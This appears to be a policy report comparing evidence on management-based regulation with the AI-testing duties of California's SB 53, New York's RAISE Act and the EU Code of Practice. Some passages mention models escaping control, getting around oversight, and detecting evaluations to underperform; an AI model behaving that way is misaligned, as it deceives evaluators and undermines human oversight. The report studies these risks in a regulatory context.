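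Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities. Coglianese and Nash report that he found economic, regulatory and community factors all influenced accident and injury rates. These findings help explain why some plants have more accidents than others, but they do not measure what compulsory planning achieved. The federal rules applied nationwide, so researchers could not use Bennear's method of comparing states with and without rules.

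In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which was subject to both rules, killed 15 people and injured about 180. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a low rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls, for a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions. Environmental Resource Center's *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (2017), in summarising the National Academies' report, notes that people often scrutinise safety rules after an accident. But one explosion cannot show whether a rule failed, because nobody knows how many others the rule prevented.

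The same difficulty is clearer in offshore oil. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, Britain required every operator to submit a safety case, a documented argument that it has identified the major hazards on its installation and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. The operator needs the regulator's acceptance before it can run the installation, which makes this management-based duty much stricter than the Massachusetts law.

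No platform disaster on that scale has occurred in British waters since the requirement began in 1993, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. Suppose such disasters used to happen once every 20 years on average, and safety cases changed nothing. The chance of 33 years without one would still be e^(−33/20), or about 19%. It would take about 60 years without a disaster to bring that chance down to 5%. Even if safety cases had halved the rate, to one disaster every 40 years, the chance of 60 years without one would be only e^(−60/40), or about 22%.

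Britain also made other changes at the same time, including moving offshore safety from the energy department, which promoted oil production, to the national safety regulator. The United States did not require safety cases and had the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, which killed 11 workers, but a difference of one disaster between two countries could easily be chance. The National Academies included both the American and North Sea offshore sectors in their case studies, according to slides by Coglianese, but they acknowledge that the effects of rules on catastrophic risk can be difficult to assess.

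### Why results vary from firm to firm

Bennear presented her early results at a Harvard conference where other researchers reported weaker or more ambiguous ones. Coglianese and Nash drew the findings together. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, managers whose customers had required them to adopt an environmental management system reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than managers at firms without one, but no significant difference in other areas. The managers were judging their own performance, so they may have overstated the improvement.

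A voluntary EPA programme for metal finishers shows how a study without a good baseline can mislead. The roughly 300 firms that joined demonstrated improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the programme began in 1998. In Boston, the Charles River became cleaner after the EPA set a public clean-up goal, but researchers gave much of the credit to the accompanying inspections and enforcement.

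Some of the variation may come from managers' attitudes. Robert Kagan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied paper mills in four countries and found that the most committed firms, which he called "true believers", had better environmental results than reluctant ones. If commitment produces both good plans and good results, a law that forces a reluctant firm to write a plan may achieve little. One consultant at the conference had also seen better results at companies that wanted a management system than at companies under pressure to have one.

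Planning can still help firms that are merely inattentive, because managers may not pay to look for savings unless a law requires it. But many participants thought that the largest improvements need heavy investment or a different business strategy, and that only strict performance standards or rules requiring specific technologies would produce them. The paperwork also takes a lot of time. One participant guessed that the EPA's chemical accident rule took nearly 100,000 hours of managers' time a year.

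Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies can improve environmental performance, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to use these strategies as its main approach. They put this more mildly in the published abstract, writing only that such strategies are unlikely to become the mainstay of environmental protection but still deserve greater consideration. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese are similarly cautious about a wider group of flexible rules, describing the gains as "marginal and at times only potential" and questioning whether they justify using such rules more often.

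In 2025, nearly two decades after Bennear's paper, Coglianese and Crum argued for applying management-based regulation to AI. They cited her study and the one on juice as examples of success, but added that positive results are "never guaranteed".

### What carries over to AI testing

The best of these studies depended on frequent harms, which catastrophic AI risk lacks. As far as is publicly known, no frontier model has yet contributed to a catastrophe large enough to meet the state laws' definition, so researchers have no baseline from which to measure a decline. They could count smaller incidents instead, but Texas City shows the danger of relying on them. The number of people who extract mildly harmful answers from a model may be as poor a guide to the chance of an epidemic as BP's injury rate was to the chance of an explosion.

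Inspection carries over better because a developer can keep a model's weights. An inspector with access to them could repeat the virology exam a year later, whereas a food inspector cannot retest food that someone has eaten. Retesting would also help with the reporting problem in the pollution studies. If developers' reported scores rise after a testing law takes effect, their models may have become more dangerous, or their testers may have stopped relying on plain prompts. Repeating the exam on an older model with the new methods would help separate the two explanations.

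AI developers know some of the hazards of their models, but they understand them less well than juice makers understand theirs. Juice makers know which microbes make people ill and how much heat kills them, while AI developers know that they should test for help with biological weapons but not how much danger a given score represents. A new model may also have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Developers that publish their models' weights also have something like the oyster problem, because users can run the models without the developer's filters, which leaves the developer with no control point after release.

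Bennear's result may also apply poorly to AI because carrying out a plan can save a factory money, whereas a developer that finds a dangerous ability is more likely to face extra costs and delay. Frontier developers have the staff and funds for serious planning, an advantage Coglianese and Nash associate with large multinational firms. But developers also face strong global competition, which Coglianese and Nash expect to make such planning less effective.

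Supporters of management-based rules for AI have good evidence that compulsory planning can change how firms handle familiar, measurable harms, but not that it prevents catastrophes. Critics who dismiss the rules as paperwork cannot prove their case from the disaster record either, because a few decades of data would rarely reveal even a large benefit. This lack of evidence is no reason to prefer prescriptive or performance-based rules, whose effects on rare disasters are just as hard to measure. Regulators tend to combine required management systems with rules about specific sources of risk, as the National Academies observe, and much of the evidence from food safety is about such combinations rather than management systems alone.

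For AI, researchers could more easily measure whether a law improves the testing itself, by tracking the gap between a developer's score and an independent team's score on the same model. A comparison group would be harder to find. Bennear could compare factories in different states, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act largely bind the same few companies. Smaller developers are exempt from most of the state duties, but they have less money for testing. A before-and-after comparison could repeat the mistake with the metal finishers, because the large developers were already testing their models before the laws took effect.

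## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, clause by clause

Both state laws base their testing duties on the frontier AI framework, a document that the developer writes for itself. SB 53 added California's version as section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code. New York's amended RAISE Act reuses most of the same wording, but a few of its changes matter for testing.

### California's framework and its ten topics

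A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. In the text at Public.Law, the framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
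3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
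9. governing itself internally so that all this happens;
10. assessing and managing the risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The table classifies the clauses of section 22757.12 that bear on testing.

| Clause | What the developer must do | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Framework | Write, publish, implement and comply with a plan on the ten topics | Management-based | The developer plans for catastrophic risk as a whole and has to carry out its plan |
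| (a)(2) Thresholds | Describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds | Management-based | The developer picks the result that counts, so the law sets no performance standard |
| (b)(1) Annual review | Review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate" | Management-based | The law orders more planning but leaves any change to the developer |
| (b)(2) Changes | Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Prescriptive (disclosure) | The law fixes an act and a deadline, but no standard for a good justification |
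| (c)(2) Release summaries | By the time of release, summarise its risk assessments, their results, the part outside evaluators played and other steps under the framework | Prescriptive (disclosure) | The law lists the contents of the report, but the framework determines which assessments there are to report |
| (d) Internal-use summaries | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Prescriptive (disclosure) | The law fixes what to send and to whom, but lets the developer choose a different schedule |
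| (e) Misleading statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with the framework | Prescriptive (a broadly worded ban) | The law forbids an act, whatever the model can do |

The table classes the disclosure clauses as prescriptive because they seem meant to inform outsiders. SB 53's findings (Emerging Technology Observatory copy) mention public trust and the need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. The release summaries probably also have some management-based effect.

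### No required test and no pass mark

Section 22757.12 does not require a developer to run a particular test, elicit a model's full capabilities, or hold back a model that scores above a certain level. Its only figures are periods of time: one year, 30 days, three months, and the five years a developer must keep material it has redacted.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, describes the bill to legislators as "very light-touch" and notes that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The statute encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

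Under California's SB 53, as under the management-based draft clause, a model that scores 55% on the virology exam needs more safeguards only if its developer's framework sets the threshold below that score. The law makes the developer's threshold legally binding but does not specify what it should be.

The developer could also raise its threshold from 50% to 60% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework with a justification three weeks later. This carries risks. The release report is due by Tuesday and has to summarise the results, so readers could compare the model's 55% with the 50% threshold in the framework already published. If the developer claimed on Tuesday to have followed its framework, the claim might mislead anyone who had only the old version. A court might also decide that the new framework does not count until it is published, since the statute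 makes writing and publishing parts of one duty. The developer could avoid all these problems by publishing the change before releasing the model.

Topic 6 gives the developer a similar choice about when to test again. A developer must publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, and its framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company that retrains a released model on more biology papers would apply its own criteria to decide whether the change requires a new public report.

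### How thin a framework could lawfully be

A developer that wanted to promise as little as possible might publish something like this (the text is invented):

> *Thresholds.* A model may pose a catastrophic risk if it answers more than half of our weapons questions correctly, completes a cyberattack on our practice network without help, or copies itself out of that network. *Assessment.* We run each test once, with plain prompts, on the version we intend to release. *Mitigations.* If a model crosses a threshold, our head of safety decides which safeguards are appropriate and whether to release it. *Third parties.* We do not ordinarily use outside evaluators.

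This would probably satisfy California's law with a sentence or two added on each of the other topics. The developer runs its exam with plain prompts, gets 38%, and reports that the model is below the threshold and that no outside evaluators took part. It has described its approach, followed it and summarised the result, and no clause requires it to test the model more rigorously.

The statute does set a minimum breadth. It defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and its definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of incident: expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from control. A framework that dealt only with viruses would omit most of these risks. Topic 10 also requires the developer to address models it uses internally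 but has not released.

The statute seems to rule out a framework with no assessment of catastrophic risk. It requires developers to explain "how" they assess such risks, it requires protocols that assess risk, and topic 2 refers to thresholds that the developer uses. The committee's analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess these risks, which suggests that a developer could state that it does not test for them at all. Judges sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but the text here seems clear enough without one. "Whether and how" fits topic 5 better, where "we do not use third parties" may be a complete and lawful answer.

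The ban on misleading statements is the clause most likely to catch weak testing, but it does not penalize a developer for avoiding a test that might give a bad result. If the developer had also run the exam with full elicitation and got 55%, publishing only the 38% as the measure of the model's ability would probably be misleading. If it never ran the better test and described its plain prompts honestly, it would not violate the ban. SB 53 also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

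Redactions could make the public version even less detailed. A developer may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the kind of material removed and explains why. The exam questions would easily qualify, but withholding a bare threshold of 50% would be harder to justify.

This looseness resulted partly from bargaining. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, earlier versions of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million, but lawmakers removed the audits and cut the penalty to $1 million to meet objections. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote that they appreciated the amendments to the level of detail required in frameworks. The committee had also noticed that developers' existing model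 cards vary so widely in depth that some models can look safer than others when they are not. SB 53 accepts a model card as the release report and lists items to cover, but it sets no common format or depth, so that problem is likely to continue.

### What California can penalise

Section 22757.15 lists four grounds for a penalty. A large frontier developer can be liable if it does not publish or send a compliant document, makes a banned statement, does not report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

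The last ground makes the plan legally enforceable. If the framework promises ten attempts per question and the testers make only one, the Attorney General can sue without having to show that anyone was in danger or determine whether ten is the right number.

The clause sets no penalty for skipping the annual review unless the developer promised a review in its framework, which topic 6 makes likely. It sets the maximum "per violation" but does not explain how to count violations, so a developer that skipped ten promised tests might owe up to $1 million or up to $10 million. The trade groups worried that a paperwork error might bring a $1 million fine, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. The statute does not include the 60 days, but it does tie the amount of the fine to the severity of the violation.

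California also has to find out when a developer breaks its promise. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. These employees would know if a team had skipped the elicitation it promised. The protection does not cover contractors, so a hired red-teamer who saw the same thing would have to rely on other laws.

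### New York wants the framework "in detail"

New York's amendments (chapter 96 of the laws of 2026) list the same ten topics as California's law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two laws' required frameworks "identical", which is right about the topics but leaves out the words "in detail" in New York's law.

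The thin framework above would be harder to defend in New York. "We run each test once, with plain prompts" omits how many questions there are, who wrote them and what the model may use. A state lawyer could argue that this lack of detail makes the framework noncompliant. But the developer could fix this by describing the same weak test at length, because "in detail" sets a standard for the description and not for the test. The requirement still has some value, since the state can enforce each added detail as a promise. A developer that publishes one framework for both states will have to write it to New York's standard from January 2027.

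When Governor Hochul signed the first version, she announced in a memo an agreement to add frameworks with "standardized criteria to promote transparency" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amended text standardises the headings but contains no criteria for what goes under them.

The two states also differ on who controls the timing of reports about internal use. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the new schedule to be "agreed upon by the office", which is DIGIT. Current guidance from DIGIT's parent department makes the reports due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review.

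New York's statute, like California's, requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* lists a duty to "file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks", but the statute does not require an assessment every quarter. A developer that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise, and whether it should have made one depends on its framework.

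Section 1427 has the same four grounds for a penalty as California's law, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, but sets a higher maximum for repeated violations. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster points out, so New York has fewer ways to learn of a breach than California does.

### Whether New York could write rules about tests

SB 53 gives no California agency the power to make rules about frameworks or tests. The Office of Emergency Services may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's, and the Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's section 1429, by contrast, lets DIGIT adopt regulations to implement the Act "as needed" and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's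 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority "broad" and says the New York department may seek a leading role in AI like the one it has in cybersecurity.

The section does not mention the content of tests. Its reach depends on the kind of rule. The four rules below are hypothetical.

DIGIT's safest option would be to explain what "in detail" means. It might decide that a developer has described a threshold in detail only if the framework names the tests behind it, the tools and number of attempts the model gets in those tests, and what the developer will do if a model crosses it. That would implement section 1421 without adding a new duty. It would also do much of what the American meat inspection agency did when it refused to let plants cite good manufacturing practices in place of their own limits.

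A rule requiring developers to report the harness, token budget and full settings of every assessment also looks lawful, because section 1429 expressly covers additional reporting. DIGIT and the new centre at Binghamton could then see from the filing that a score of 38% came from plain prompts, though the rule would not directly improve the test.

DIGIT's authority to order developers to run a state virology exam and report the score is more doubtful. DIGIT could argue that this is a reporting requirement, and that the legislature called for "standardized, and objective disclosures" in its findings, which developers cannot provide if each uses a different test. But the examples in section 1429 are information about past incidents, plans and protocols, and copies of frameworks, all of which developers already have or must prepare, whereas an exam would make them produce something new. Because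 the legislature had just repealed stricter duties, a court might also doubt that it meant an agency to restore them.

A maximum threshold, such as a rule that no developer may set its limit above 50%, would be the hardest to defend because it would govern the developer's decision, not just what the developer reports. American meat inspectors lost a case in 2001 over Salmonella standards that went beyond their statute, and DIGIT's statute does not address acceptable results.

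DIGIT could also try to add questions about testing to the disclosure statement that large developers must file. Section 1428 forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The section lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so DIGIT would face the objection that the legislature had a registration form in mind.

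New York could use its rulemaking power to turn a loosely specified management-based duty into a tightly specified one, but it would probably need a new statute to make the duty prescriptive or performance-based.

### The clauses New York repealed

The first version of the RAISE Act contained stronger duties. The legislature passed it in June 2025 as S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text. Section 2 of the amending bill repeals that version's entire article and replaces it with a new one. On a literal reading, the first version would have taken effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before the governor signed the repeal, but the amendments postponed that date.

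| First version | Type | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment of a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | General duty | Nothing |
| "Appropriate safeguards" to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm | General duty, worded as an action | The mitigations that the developer describes in its framework |
| A safety protocol with the testing procedure "in detail" and protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Management-based, with a standard for the plan's quality | A framework that describes ten topics "in detail" |
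| Records of tests and results detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure | Prescriptive | Published summaries of assessments and results |

The deployment ban was the only clause in either state's law about whether a model was safe enough to release. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon or a model's own criminal conduct. It did not define an "unreasonable" risk, so the developer with the 55% score could not have known for certain whether it was allowed to release. The ban's advantage was that a developer gained nothing by failing to measure a risk, because the risk would have been just as unreasonable either way. Under the present law, a developer that runs a poor test and reports it honestly has complied. The ban also applied to more than public release, because the first version defined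 "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model.

The record-keeping clause was prescriptive, but it did not set a standard for test quality, since a developer can document a bad test perfectly. It would still have made bad tests easier to expose, because an outside team could have used the records to repeat the plain run and then shown how much the score rose with better elicitation. However, developers had to make these records only "as and when reasonably possible". The amended Act requires summaries, which do not give enough detail for anyone to repeat a test.

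Less obviously, New York dropped its standard for the plan itself. The first version required the protocol to describe reasonable protections that, if implemented, would appropriately reduce the risk. This wording is vague, but a court could have used it to judge a 60% threshold. The amended Act requires the developer only to describe what it does.

The amendments also reduced the remedies. The first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. Section 1427 of the amended Act provides only for penalties. A $10 million penalty would have been less than the $20 million that the developer in the earlier example saves by ignoring its plan, but an injunction could have stopped the release.

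An earlier print of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, was even stricter. It required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to write their protocols so that a third party could "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. The bill that passed contained neither requirement. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the bill held developers to "even less than what they promised" but was "establishing some baselines."

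New York gained something from the exchange. Developers must now publish summaries of their test results, whereas the first version only required them to keep records. The amended Act adds topics that the old protocol did not list, such as the use of outside evaluators, and requires regular reports on internal use. It lowers the threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. One practitioner quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* thinks the new framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk than the old protocol did. New York also has an office with staff and rulemaking power, which could restore much of the lost record-keeping by regulation but could hardly restore the deployment ban.

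### Transparency law or management-based law?

Judging by their clauses, both laws are mainly management-based and also impose disclosure duties. Neither contains a performance-based clause or, since the repeal, a general duty to keep unsafe models off the market.

Many people who worked on the laws would instead call them transparency laws. California's is titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's section 1421 has the heading "Transparency requirements", and both legislatures declared an intent "to create more transparency". Anthropic, which supported SB 53, praised it for relying on "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, the predecessor that Governor Newsom vetoed. Critics use the same label as a complaint. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*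 objects that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions" and notes that it requires no red-teaming or independent audit and never forbids a release.

Anthropic's letter contrasts disclosure with technical mandates, but this omits the category in between, where the state enforces a plan that the developer wrote. Suppose a developer's framework promises filters for any model that scores above 50%, its model scores 55%, and the developer releases it without filters and publishes that fact. This would be legal under a pure disclosure law because the developer told the truth, but it would violate SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act because the developer did not comply with its own framework. The letter itself lists this among the bill's effects, saying that developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties".

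The duty to comply must do more than keep the disclosures honest, because the ban on misleading statements already covers dishonest claims about compliance. The legislatures may still have intended the duty only to keep disclosures honest, much as a law against false advertising makes a shop honour its posted prices.

The critics have a stronger case when they object to how little the plan has to contain. Of the four choices that Coglianese and Lazer use to compare management-based rules, both states took the strict option on only one, by requiring developers to follow their plans. They list the topics a plan must cover but set no standard of quality, and they do not approve plans in advance. They also do not require an audit afterwards, so Stanford Law School is right that the laws lack verified compliance. A developer that skipped the elicitation it promised could file its 38% and hear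 nothing more unless an employee spoke up or an official asked for the transcripts. New York has more power to ask, because DIGIT can demand more information by regulation, while California protects the employee better.

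## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, layer by layer

California and New York regulate testing through a document that the developer writes. The European Union's AI Act requires testing directly, in a single sentence, and leaves the details to two further layers: a voluntary Code of Practice, and harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

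### Article 55 orders the evaluation directly

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to "providers" of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning developers that put such models on the European market. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and must carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. A separate clause requires them to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level.

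The requirement to evaluate is prescriptive, because it requires an action and attaches no consequence to the score. It is also very unspecific, since the provider chooses which evaluations to run. But a provider that released a model without evaluating it would violate the Act regardless of what it had promised in its own framework. In California, an official would have to find a fault in the developer's documents or a promise that the developer broke.

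The words "state of the art" also require tests to meet a standard of quality. The plain run of the virology exam, with its score of 38%, would probably fall short because the testers did not use well-known ways to bring out more of the model's ability. A framework that promised only plain prompts might meet California's rules, but a developer could not rely on it as a defence in the EU.

Article 55's requirement that evaluation protocols be standardised is in tension with its requirement that they reflect the state of the art. People need time to agree on a protocol, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from new to nearly useless in little more than a year. The article does not settle what a provider should do when the agreed protocol is no longer the best one.

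The clause on adversarial testing is more clearly prescriptive because it names a kind of test and requires a record. But it does not specify who attacks the model, for how long or with what tools.

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is management-based because it requires the provider to manage the whole risk without setting a level to which it must be reduced. It comes close to a general duty, since after a disaster the Commission could argue that the provider had plainly failed to mitigate the risk. But unlike the first version of the RAISE Act, Article 55 does not expressly forbid releasing an unreasonably risky model.

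The European duty may also have a gap that the state laws do not. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes from the Act research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. It is therefore uncertain how far Article 55 applies to a model that a company uses only internally, whereas California and New York require summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

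### Eight requirements of the Code

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that a company accepts by signing. The European Commission (2025) tells providers that they can rely on this chapter to comply with the Act's duties on systemic risk, although the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

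The table classifies the eight requirements that matter most for testing.

| Requirement | What a signatory must do | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Commitment 1) | Write, carry out and update a framework for managing systemic risk | Management-based | The provider plans for the whole risk and has to follow its plan |
| Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Define measurable tiers of risk and justify how it uses them to decide what is acceptable | Management-based | The provider picks the result that counts |
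| Decision to proceed (Measure 4.2) | Proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable | Management-based, worded like a general duty | The ban depends on the provider's own criteria |
| Rigour (Appendix 3.1) | Make its evaluations valid and reproducible | Test-quality standard | The Code sets the quality of the measurement and leaves the method open |
| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | Use at least state-of-the-art techniques to bring out the model's abilities | Test-quality standard | As above |
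| Time and resources (Appendix 3.4) | Give testers adequate access, computing power, staff and time | Prescriptive (procedure), loosely specified | The Code names the inputs but mostly leaves the amounts open |
| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless an exception applies | Prescriptive (procedure) | The provider must take this step whatever the model scores |
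| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Send the AI Office its results, methods and reasons for proceeding | Prescriptive (disclosure) | The Code fixes the contents, the recipient and the deadline |

The two test-quality standards have no equivalent in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### A standard for elicitation

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, treats this as a firm requirement and the particular techniques as examples. A provider can adjust the model's computing time, tools, prompts or fine-tuning, but does not have to use any particular one.

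The Code also requires testers to have at least the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. If a weapon maker could plausibly fine-tune the model on biology papers, the virology testers must do so too. At a minimum, testers must also match the way the provider expects people to use the model, including any supporting software.

This second comparison is relevant to the choice of harness, which strongly affected GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores. If customers will use a model with its provider's own memory features, the provider should test it with those features. The Code therefore puts elicitation ahead of comparability between models.

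Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them. Samwald and colleagues define deception to include a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Unlike a ban on defeat devices, this definition covers a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Because a provider can never be certain it has found such behaviour, the standard requires good methods rather than a guarantee.

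The "state of the art" changes with the field, unlike a named test. The Code's glossary defines best practice as what providers of the most capable models accept, and the state of the art as the forefront that goes beyond best practice. A provider therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its rivals use it too. But it may use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. For instance, if a model failed even basic biology questions under a simple but fair test, the provider wouldn't need to fine-tune it for a month.

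This flexibility makes the standard hard to enforce. The AI Office would need experts to argue that a technique was at the forefront on the date of the test, and the provider's experts might disagree in good faith. The Code sets no figure that would settle the dispute, such as a maximum gap between the provider's score and an independent team's.

The demand for rigour is more concrete in the glossary, which lists ways to show that a result is accurate, such as using a large enough sample, measuring statistical significance and keeping test questions out of the training data. It also lists ways to show that others could reproduce the result, including giving the AI Office the evaluation's data and code. A provider that reported a score of 55% on 200 questions without the margin of error, about 7 points, would have trouble showing that its evaluation was rigorous.

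### Evaluators' time and independence

Under the Code, evaluators must have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests competently. The Code's best-known number, "at least 20 business days", is only an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. A signatory could allow 10 days and explain why that was enough for a familiar test. An official can use the figure as a starting point for questions, but cannot prove a violation simply by counting days.

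Similarly, under the staffing rules, a doctorate or three years of relevant work indicates that an evaluator is qualified, but neither is required. The Code is firmer about preventing falsely low scores. Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that lower the score.

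Outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one AI company might not qualify to evaluate that company. This requirement reduces the pressure on evaluators to be lenient, but the provider still chooses them.

The Code protects evaluators who study a model after its release. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. METR lacked these protections when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement.

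A signatory can do without outside evaluators before release in two cases. One is that it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this as a model "already proven comparably safe", which overstates what the Code requires. The provider has to show three things:

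- it does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- it knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The earlier model qualifies without having passed a full assessment under the Code if it was on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025, the provider knows enough about it, and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

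This exemption is the closest the Code comes to a performance-based rule, because a model's score helps decide its provider's legal duties. If the earlier model scored 33% on the virology exam, a new model that scored 31% could avoid outside testing for biological risk, provided it met the other conditions, but one that scored 55% could not. The provider benefits from a low score, so the exemption's reliability depends on how well the provider elicits the model's capabilities. The Code therefore requires providers to follow the Code's general evaluation rules when they run these benchmarks.

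### What the AI Office sees

A signatory's Model Report must include all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks and describe how the testers elicited and scored the model's performance. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official who read the samples from the plain run would see within minutes that the model had refused many of the questions.

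California does not require release summaries to contain anything like this, and developers may redact them. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. But the public may see less in Europe than in California, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

A provider must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office does not approve it in advance. A provider acting in good faith can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim one, so customers may already be using the model when the full report arrives. The Office can demand changes afterwards, but a provider that has published its model's weights cannot recall every copy.

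For its most capable models, a signatory normally has to update the report every six months. It also has to update the report when a discovery, such as a much better evaluation method, undermines its earlier reasoning. This reduces a problem in SB 53, where the developer's own framework describes when a modified model needs a new report.

### The provider still chooses the limit

The Code sets strict rules for how a provider measures its model but lets the provider decide what result is too dangerous. The provider's Framework must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. One provider can still set its virology threshold at 60% while a rival sets it at 50%.

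Unlike California, the EU expects the provider to justify that choice. Under the Code, the provider must explain how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin for possible errors such as under-elicitation. Suppose a provider with a 60% threshold subtracts the exam's 7-point margin of error and acts at 53%. A model that scores 55% would then need more safeguards. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so another provider might subtract 3 points, act at 57%, and release the same model without the extra safeguards.

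The Code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but a Commission page quoted by AI for Less Suffering lists the company as a signatory, so it has still undertaken to assess manipulation in Europe.

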